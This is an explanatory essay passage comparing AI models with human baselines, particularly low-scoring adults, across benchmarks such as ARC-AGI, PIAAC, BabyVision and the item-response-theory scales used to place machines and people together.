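The result reversed when the researchers pooled the answers. They formed groups of 5 to 90 people, as well as groups of GPT-4o runs, and took each group's most popular answer. They estimated that the human groups got 96.0% of the MRMET right and the GPT-4o groups 92.4%. On the RMET, the estimates were 99.8% for the human groups and 95.9% for the GPT-4o groups. People make different mistakes, so a vote cancels many of them. GPT-4o tended to repeat its mistakes, so pooling its runs corrected fewer of them.

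The arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. If five people are each right 77% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.77^k\, 0.23^{5-k} \approx 0.24 + 0.40 + 0.27 \approx 0.92$$

The vote adds 15 points although nobody in the group has improved. Counting the group as right whenever at least one of the five is right adds even more, because that happens 99.9% of the time.

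Real people are less independent than this, because the same items confuse many of them. Suppose that each person is right 95% of the time on half the items and 59% on the other half. The individual average is still 77%, but the majority is now right only 83% of the time. On an item that most people get wrong, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single person.

Whether a machine beats people can therefore depend on whether the people's answers are pooled. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science to predict how strongly answers to pairs of personality questions would correlate. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus made better predictions than the vast majority of individuals in both groups. But when the researchers took the median of the academics' predictions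 for each pair, the academics did better than both models on most measures.

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the player has to apply the same change to a new grid. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists human scores of 77% for average individuals and 98% for a panel, but the 98% seems to be one person's score rather than a pooled one. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved all of them. The LessWrong post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* traces the "Human Panel" entry on the leaderboard to the better of these two.

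The individual figure matches a study by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, who gave the public puzzles to 1,729 MTurk workers, with three attempts at each. Put together, the human scores on ARC-AGI-1 look like this:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 64.2% | Average crowd worker, public evaluation puzzles |
| 76.2% | Average crowd worker, easier training puzzles |
| 98% | Better of two testers, private puzzles |
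| 98.8% | Public puzzles that at least one of about ten crowd workers solved |
| 100% | Private puzzles that at least one of two testers solved |

Only the last two are pooled. The gap between 77% and 98% comes from comparing ordinary crowd workers with one very good solver, on different puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a further set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power. Allowing for the different puzzles, o3 was about as good as the average crowd worker or better, and clearly worse than the better tester. Both comparisons were accurate, but they could have led to very different headlines.

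Even the individual scores don't measure the low end of human ability very well. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 21% of a sample of the evaluation puzzles, so it technically outscored the 16.7% of workers who solved none. But most workers saw only five puzzles, and someone who can solve 30% of such puzzles will fail five in a row about 17% of the time. A quarter of the workers also dropped out before finishing, and some of the zeros may come from people who gave up after a puzzle or two.

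The later versions of the benchmark do have pooled baselines. ARC-AGI-2's human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of as many as ten who tried it. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. The LessWrong post estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the puzzles used for the leaderboard. It also notes that Gemini Deep Think, a Google system, had reached 85%, which is far above that estimated average but below the official human score.

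The two-person rule also admits some puzzles that few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it is still about 26%. ARC Prize also describes every ARC-AGI-3 game as solvable by humans, but its table for the 25 public games lists 145 wins in 342 plays, or 42%.

Pooling raises machine scores too. In the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one entry. Comparing ten people with one program therefore favors the people. LeGris and colleagues compared a program built on GPT-4o with the roughly ten people who had tried each evaluation puzzle. They found 225 puzzles that at least one person had solved but the program had not, and two that only the program had solved.

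HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense, is a clearer example of a majority vote. The test taker reads the start of a scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog, and picks the most plausible of four continuations. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports a human score of 95.6%, against 47.3% for the best model at the time. The human score comes from the majority answer of five crowd workers on each question. By the formula, five independent voters would each need to be right only about 82% of the time to reach 95.6%. The workers' errors were surely not independent, so the average worker probably scored higher than 82%, but a model at 90% could have been below the human baseline and above the average worker.

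Zellers and colleagues had also filtered the questions. On the part of HellaSwag that came from video captions, people at first agreed with the official answer only 60% of the time. The researchers replaced wrong answers that workers found realistic and kept the questions with the most agreement, which raised agreement to 94%. Like the majority vote, this filtering hides most of the differences between individual people.

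A single leaderboard can mix pooled and individual baselines. Most human scores on the language benchmark SuperGLUE are majority votes, but the 80% for deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%, according to Declerck and colleagues. The leaderboard combines these into one overall human score. A pooled baseline can show that people can collectively find the answers, but not how low individual scores go.

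### Equal totals, different abilities

A machine and a person can get the same total score without being able to do the same things. Suppose a test has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. A weak adult solves 90% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones, while a machine solves 50% of each. Both get 50 items right and so have the same percentile, but at most 30 of those items can be the same. The adult would be much more useful to an employer who needs easy work done.

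The tie also depends on the mix of items. If *w* is the share of easy items, the totals are:

$$\text{adult} = 0.9w + 0.1(1-w), \qquad \text{machine} = 0.5w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5$$

The adult scores 74% when 80% of the items are easy, well above the machine, but 26% when only 20% are easy, well below it. A test designer could put this machine above or below this adult just by choosing the questions, and the machine's percentile in a population of such adults would change too.

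Profiles like the machine's do occur. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out that AI models often do badly on questions people find easy and well on questions people find hard. For example, LeGris and colleagues show an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that nearly every worker solved but the leading programs of 2024 did not.

People and programs can also differ in their wrong answers. In the same study, when people or programs got a grid wrong but its size right, about 19% of the squares were wrong on average for both, so by that measure they were equally close to the solution. But people's wrong grids differed from the programs' in about 25% of their squares, so the errors were often in different places. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence that people and programs made different kinds of errors. The evidence would be stronger with the same comparison between pairs of people, since two people who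 misread a puzzle may also misread it differently.

People's wrong answers were also more often copies of a grid they had been shown (9.2% on the evaluation puzzles, compared with 3.5% or less for the programs). A second try raised people's score by about a quarter and the programs' scores by less than a tenth, so a person and a program with the same score on the first attempt could score quite differently on the second.

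## Everyday tasks: where weak adults are outscored and where they are not

Reading and arithmetic are the everyday tasks with the best data on weak adults. The OECD tests both in its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which samples whole adult populations and uses the kinds of texts, forms, tables and graphs people see at home and at work. PIAAC places people and questions on the same scale, from below Level 1 up to Level 5. Someone at Level 3 has a 67% chance of answering a Level 3 question correctly.

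Many people score near the bottom of this scale. In 2023, 31% of adults in OECD countries scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*. The share was 13% in Japan, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. These adults typically struggle to find one explicitly stated fact in a short text, fill out a basic form or calculate with whole numbers.

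About a tenth of this group never took the test. Some answered only questions about their background. Others did not know the survey's language well enough to do that and gave only basic details in a short interview, which the OECD offered in 43 languages. The OECD estimated both groups' scores from their backgrounds. Of the people who gave only the short interview, 91% were born abroad and 31% had a post-secondary qualification, so many of them presumably read well in another language. A machine that outscores them in the survey's language, such as Danish, may still read less well than they do in their own.

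### Reading and arithmetic

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* used expert judgments to compare AI with these adults and did not test any AI system. Eleven computer scientists judged in 2021 whether AI could solve each PIAAC question, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning added ratings for numeracy. The OECD used the majority opinion on each question, leaving out answers of "maybe" and "don't know". It then compared the share of questions that AI could solve, by this majority view, with adults' chances of success on the same test.

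| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, in the experts' judgment | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Level 2 adult | 41% | 52% |
| Level 3 adult | 67% | 74% |
| Level 4 adult | 86% | 90% |

In literacy, AI performs between a Level 3 and a Level 4 adult. Across the countries in the survey's first round, 54% of adults read below Level 3 and 10% read above it, so AI would be between the 54th and 90th percentiles.

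On these estimates, AI had passed the low end of reading before the OECD began measuring. In a 2016 pilot, also with 11 computer scientists, AI's expected literacy score was 55%, already a little above the average adult. In both years the experts expected AI to solve every question at Level 1 and below, the questions that give weak readers trouble. The expected score rose only on harder questions, by a little over 20 points at Level 2, by 20 points at Level 3 and by 50 points, to 70%, on the hardest. The OECD attributes these gains to the large language models that appeared from 2018 onwards.

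However, these are pooled expert opinions about a technology. An expert could say yes to two questions while thinking of a different program for each, whereas a person taking the test has to answer every question alone.

This ambiguity affected the numeracy results most. Of the 15 experts, five thought AI would fail most of the questions and five thought it would solve most of them, so a single vote often decided the group's rating. The optimists imagined a separate program for each question, while the pessimists imagined one system that could handle any problem of that type, including problems outside the test. In discussion, they largely agreed that narrow programs could pass the test and that a general system was not yet possible. The numeracy figures also show AI getting worse between 2016 and 2021, which the OECD calls implausible.

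On the easiest numeracy questions, the experts expected AI to do about as well as low-performing adults, and on the hardest they expected it to match Level 3 adults. Its expected lead over weak adults therefore came from questions that weak adults mostly get wrong. If the experts were right, an employer who needed simple sums done would have gained little by replacing a weak adult with the AI of 2021.

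The first scores from actual systems partly supported the pessimists. The OECD gave OpenAI's models tasks from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, both beat the average student in reading and science, but in mathematics they solved 35% and 40% of the tasks, against 51% for students. These averages don't show how many students the models outscored. If students' mathematics scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for example, GPT-3.5 would have outscored about 21% of students and GPT-4 about 29%.

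The experts of 2021 predicted that AI would solve all of PIAAC's literacy and numeracy questions by 2026. Their main worry about numeracy was that the questions mix text with pictures, tables and graphs. AI has since largely overcome that obstacle. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published test results for its own new model and its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 94.8% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and 88.9% on CharXiv's questions about scientific charts. These are not PIAAC questions, and a system can score 95% on one test and still fail occasional questions on another. But most everyday arithmetic is easier than these problems, so the leading models of late 2026 very likely outscore nearly all weak adults on PIAAC.

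The OECD's newer, broader measure can give a misleading impression of the low end. *From PISA to AI* introduces this measure, which rates AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, such as language and problem solving, and concludes that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales". But level 5 stands for the full range of human ability in an area, so a system can be far below level 5 and still be much better than many people. The ratings also cover only systems released up to the end of 2024. Language models got a 1 for problem solving, which looks very out of date after a year in which they proved famous theorems.

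The OECD's more lasting caveat is that a good PIAAC score is weaker evidence of general skill in a machine than in a person. When a person does well on a reading test, we can infer that they will cope with similar texts elsewhere, because the test was designed to sample a general skill in people. A machine may have learned something narrower that happens to work on the test.

### Knowing how to behave

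People also differ in how well they judge whether behaviour is appropriate, such as eating in class or singing on a bus. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans recruited through Prolific each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating of each scenario, then averaged its answers.

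They then measured how far each person and the model were from the human average. For a participant *i* who rated *n* scenarios, the mean absolute error is:

$$\text{MAE}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \left| r_{is} - \bar{r}_s \right|$$

Here *r* is the participant's rating of scenario *s*, and the bar marks the average rating of everyone who saw that scenario. GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than any of the 555 participants. Unlike them, it could answer in decimals, but it still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its answers to whole numbers. The researchers repeated the test in August 2025 with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

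People and models had different tasks, which weakens the comparison. The participants said how appropriate they found each behaviour, while the models predicted what people would say on average. Someone who thinks reading in church is fine, but knows that others disagree, gets a worse score for answering honestly.

We can estimate the size of this disadvantage for people. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the standard error of the average was typically 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, people differ from the average rating by a mean of 1.6 points. A model could therefore miss every average by one point and still beat the typical participant.

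Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a private taste. That is partly true, so the result is more than an artefact. But a fair test would ask people to predict the average rating too, and they would probably get closer to it than they did here.

The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7, and 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. Even so, these models seem able to predict what Americans consider polite better than the lowest-scoring participants can, at least when somebody has already described the situation in words.

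### Seeing what children see

At the start of 2026, the best evidence that AI was still behind weak adults came from vision. BabyVision consists of 388 questions of 22 types, modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. To set the adult baseline of 94.1%, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, had 16 people answer every question. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, but the gap varied a great deal from one type of question to another:

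| Type of question | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the two identical figures | 80% | 26.5% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95% | 30.0% |
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 31.6% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |

Chen and colleagues think the models failed because they turn pictures into something like words. A person following a line through a tangle keeps track of that line, but a model that describes the route step by step ("down the left side, then up to the green bin") can end up on a different line at any crossing. Two outlines that differ by a slight bulge may also get the same description. The models did better on patterns that follow a rule, which are easier to put into words.

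The comparison with children is based on much less data. Eighty children, twenty each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered 20 of the questions during a school lesson. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below the six-year-olds, while most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds. A 20-point gap is only four questions on a test this short, and all the children came from a single school population. The data were enough to show a large gap in January, but they are weak evidence for the exact age at which children overtook the models.

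In about six months, the gap between the best model and the adults on BabyVision shrank from 44 points to less than 4. In Kimi's July figures, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%.

Unlike the January models and the adults, the July models could write and run Python programs, which let them enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or compute a path through a maze. Kimi has no listed BabyVision scores without Python, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better vision. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, Python doubled the share that Claude Fable 5 solved in at least one of five attempts, from 23% to 46%. Someone who only wants a maze solved has no reason to care whether the model used Python, but it matters a lot for judging whether the model sees as a child does, because a child follows the line without writing a program.

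In January, AI had clearly not reached the low end of adult vision, since any adult who tried and could see the pictures properly was unlikely to get half of them wrong. By July, a model was within 4 points of the average of 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. If the adults' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, about three of them would have scored below 90.5%, and a representative sample of adults would probably include a larger share of such low scorers. Researchers still rely on the same 16 graduates. In October, *VISTA* (2026) tested a new way of connecting models to pictures and took its human score for the mazes and tangled lines, 92.3%, from Chen and colleagues' results.

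ChildBench has similar content, with 5,346 questions on tasks such as counting, spotting differences and following paths. *Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five-year-olds got 96%, while the best model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) got 52%, even with extra training for the task. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters, and the larger models in the study, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the paper came out in March. Given what happened on BabyVision, it would be rash to assume that the leading models of December 2026 do as badly.

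### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover, has the best human data of the newer tests. *VISTA* reports that ARC Prize had 486 members of the public play, with ten people per game, no instructions and at most 30 minutes for each game. They earned $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they completed, so they had good reason to try.

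But the scores are easy to misread. When every leading model scored below 1% in March, this did not mean that they solved 1% as many levels as people did. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, people and machines are not on the same scale. For each completed level, the score depends on the number of moves:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{moves in the human baseline}}{\text{moves by the AI}}\right)^2$$

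An unfinished level scores zero, and finishing in fewer moves than the baseline earns little or no bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it.

By this rule, many people would score far below 100%. A player who finishes every level but takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. One who matches the baseline on two levels out of five and then gives up gets 3/15, or 20%. Someone who completes only the first level, in the baseline number of moves, gets almost 7%. So in March the models scored below practically everyone who could complete the first level. By July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, it was very likely outscoring some of the people who had played, since more than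 half of all human attempts at the public games ended without a win.

The models then passed through the rest of the human range within months:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

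The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores in the right-hand column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and those in the standard harness come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The column for the provider's harness seems the better one to compare with people, because that harness preserves the reasoning behind a model's earlier moves, much as people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. In the standard harness, a model can pass notes to itself but loses that reasoning. At its lowest settings for reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 35.2% in the standard harness and at least 96.7% in the provider's, according to ARC Prize.

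The choice of harness caused some argument in July, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own harness, while the official score was 7.8%. OpenAI said its score had tripled, which implies a starting point of about 13%, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that software built for the benchmark was off limits but general settings open to every customer were fair. That rule also seems right to me for comparing machines with people, since a human player may use their own memory but not a guide to the game.

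A high score on these games may still overstate how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder describes Witness, a private test made up of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The person who runs Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did that.

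Only the most capable AI systems have overtaken weak human players. Among the cheaper and smaller models that ARC Prize tested in October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. A weak player who reliably finished the first level or two would beat all three.

### Computers and chores

AI is harder to place among adults on practical tasks. OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, has a human baseline of about 72%, and leading models exceeded that baseline early in 2026. But the baseline came from computer science students. Adults who struggle to fill out a basic form would presumably have scored much lower, which suggests that models passed the low end of adult ability some time before they passed the baseline.

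Longer office tasks are still difficult for AI models. None of the models in Kimi's July comparison got above 35% on SpreadsheetBench 2 or AutomationBench. The top agents also failed many of the personal errands on ShellBench. These results show that the agents are unreliable, but not that weak adults would do better. An adult who can't find one fact in a short text would have trouble with a folder full of receipts and out-of-date emails. But most parents, whatever their reading score, would be better than the agents at taking account of a child who needs picking up.

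Housework is the clearest case in which people at the low end of the reading scale are still ahead of AI. In the November test of a simulated humanoid robot, the leading models got no laundry into the washing machine and hardly any dishes into the dishwasher. Most adults can obviously do this, including most of those who read badly. About seven in ten adults with low literacy or numeracy are in the labour force, according to the OECD. Housework requires the whole system to work, so the result does not isolate the models' understanding of the tasks. Better control software alone can double a model's success rate, as it did when GPT-6 Astra stood bottles upright.

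### What the remaining gaps have in common

The gaps that closed fastest in 2026 were on tasks with a definite answer that a computer can check, such as mazes and games. Checkable answers make these tasks suitable for reinforcement learning, and a model with Python can often turn such a puzzle into a calculation. The gap on everyday scenes has closed more slowly. In October, the best model was still almost 38 points behind the human annotators on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Those questions, like the forgotten child on ShellBench, require a system to notice something that nobody has pointed out.

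In the social norms study, GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' views of how to behave in places like a bus very well, though hardly anyone writes those rules down. This counts against the idea that AI still lacks unwritten knowledge. AI probably did better there than on video because the study described its scenarios in words, with the two facts that mattered, the behaviour and the place, already picked out. A model watching a video has to find the relevant facts itself, and more than half of the errors on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* came from misperceiving something visible.

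This explanation is incomplete, because the models failed even when the task was clear and a simulator could easily check the result, such as whether a dish was in the dishwasher. Handling objects requires continuous small corrections, and text is of little help with those. So the models probably have at least two separate weaknesses, in picking out what matters in a scene and in controlling a body.

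Nearly every adult without a relevant disability beats the models of November 2026 at dishes and laundry, so there is hardly any overlap. Most weak adults are probably ahead on everyday scenes too, judging by the annotators' average, but that average is poor evidence about the lowest tenth of the population. On computer errands, either weak adults or the models could be ahead, and the result may well differ between the paperwork and remembering the child.

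## Whether uneven abilities can be placed on one human scale

In late 2026, the leading AI models are near the top of the adult range in reading and at the bottom in laundry. To say whether such a system is better or worse overall than the least able people, we have to combine these results into one position on a scale. AI researchers have borrowed psychologists' standard method for putting different tests on a common scale. The method assumes that what is hard for one test taker is also hard for the others, but the tasks that are hard for people are often different from those that are hard for machines.

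### How a common scale is built

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate how able the test takers are and how hard the items are, both at once, from the record of who got what right. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty β:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

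Suppose reading a bus timetable has a difficulty of −2, checking a bill 0 and comparing two loans 2. An adult with an ability of −1 has a 73% chance of getting the timetable right, a 27% chance for the bill and a 5% chance for the loans. For an adult with an ability of 1, the chances are 95%, 73% and 27%.

The two adults can be compared even if they take different items. Someone who solves half the items of difficulty −1 has an ability of −1, regardless of which items other people took. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) names this as the method's main advantage over counting right answers, and notes that the method needs larger samples. The paper's version of the model also allows for guessing and for some items separating strong from weak test takers more sharply than others. If the loan item had four options,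 guessing would raise the weaker adult's chance of answering it correctly from 5% to about 29%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied nearly the same formula to AI models and whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The dataset contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of benchmarks shared with other models connects them.

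Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind most of this work, publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on it and GPT-4 scored 126.2. These scores rank the models but don't compare them with people. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index was released without a human baseline.

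### Whether people and machines find the same things hard

Each item on such a scale has one difficulty for everyone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this assumption on four exams for which they had difficulty ratings from real students. They gave the items to 21 language models, calculated the difficulty for machines with the Rasch model, and correlated it with the difficulty for people. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both found the items hard in exactly the same order.)

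| Exam | Correlation | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlations probably make the disagreement look worse than it is. Over 90% of the models solved three quarters of the medical questions, so the questions varied little in difficulty for the models, and that weakens any correlation. The last column is more relevant to the low end of human ability. On these exams, the models hardly ever failed a question that people found easy, so a weak student could have beaten them on few questions.

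Other studies find modest agreement between what humans and models find difficult. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and the problems' difficulty for 35 models. Säuberli and colleagues compared students' success rates with the confidence of 18 open models in the right answer. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 on the easiest Cambridge reading level, but were negative on some history questions for fourth-graders. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

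Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, answer that the error rates of people and machines do rise together once researchers have a good measure of difficulty. Longer sums, longer anagrams and programming tasks that take a person more time are harder for both. This is good evidence that a scale can work within one kind of task. But it doesn't show whether a long sum is harder than a maze, and a general scale has to rank those too. The sum is harder for most people, but the maze was harder for the models of January 2026, which failed most of the mazes in BabyVision.

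### Human groups on the Rosetta Stone scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the Rosetta Stone scale by treating groups of them as models. It sorted its collection of published human scores into tiers and fitted a capability score for each tier. It then drew a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date to find when AI passed each tier.

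| Group | Who they are | Capability | When AI passed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists at PhD level | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Exceptional individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The order looks sensible only because the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. Most of the eight, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-AGI-1, are easy for people and were designed to be hard for AI. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

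Missing data explains much of this strange result. The difficulties on the scale come mainly from AI scores, so a puzzle that most models fail counts as very hard even if any adult can solve it. The average humans in the data had mostly attempted such puzzles. For instance, three volunteers got 100% on a test of visual physics, and nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. The skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science and mathematics tests. They scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

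Suppose a visual puzzle has a difficulty of 3 and a chemistry exam a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. Crowd workers get 88% on the puzzle, which puts their ability at about 5. Chemists get 80% on the exam, which puts theirs at about 3.4. The chemists therefore rank below the crowd workers, although they would probably also have got at least 88% on the puzzle if someone had given it to them.

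The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab checked this explanation by filling in missing scores. Wherever average humans had scored above 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human. The average human still ranked too high, probably because the data contained no scores for ordinary people on the hard benchmarks.

Better data could therefore put the human groups in the right order, but it could not determine where the machines belong among them. For example, a person might get 95% on puzzles and 30% on science, while a model gets 40% on puzzles and 85% on science. On a single scale, whoever has the higher capability must have the higher expected score on every benchmark, so no pair of capabilities can reproduce these four scores, however many people take the tests.

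Removing the eight benchmarks avoids the conflict by leaving out most of the tasks on which people were ahead. That is reasonable for a study of technical work, and the lab states clearly that its results apply to technical and scientific benchmarks. But it also gives an earlier date for AI passing the average human than a broader set of tasks would. We can't use the December 2022 date to say when AI passed ordinary people at everyday tasks, because many of those tasks were removed.

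That date is also based on little human data. After the removals, the lab's list has only two scores for the average human, both from crowd workers, on MMLU and ScienceQA. The scale's lowest tier is also an average, so it has no position for the weakest tenth of adults.

### A scale built from people

Romero and colleagues propose setting difficulty by the share of people who succeed, instead of by how AI models do. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would solve an item, its level is:

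$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

With a base *B* of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Each of 18 abilities and areas of knowledge has its own scale, so puzzles and chemistry don't have to be ranked together. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers start from existing test results and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, schooling and health.

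The scale works well for comparing AI with rare experts, but it compresses differences at the low end. An item that 99% of people can solve is at level 0.004, and one that 90% can solve is at 0.046, less than a twentieth of a level higher. Yet failing the first would put a system below almost everyone, while a system that failed only the second could still match the weakest tenth of people. At the top, the same nine-point gap, between items that 10% and 1% of people can solve, is a whole level. The log-odds used in item response theory would treat both ends alike.

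### The average, the weakest ability and the full profile

Researchers who accept that AI's abilities are uneven still have to decide how to summarize them. Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI out of 10 on each of ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, then adds the scores.

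| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project's website gives totals for only these two models, and both are now old. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning or for finding a path through a maze, for instance, and models have since improved greatly at such tasks. A score of 100% stands for a highly proficient adult, but the paper has no totals for actual people, so we can't tell how many adults would score below 57%.

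Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. A system could score 90% and still remember nothing from one day to the next, which would limit it severely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies their definition strictly and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not qualify, because the definition requires a system to match the adult on all ten scores.

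The underlying disagreement is about whether a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns this into a setting that can be varied. For scores *s* on *n* abilities, he uses the generalized mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

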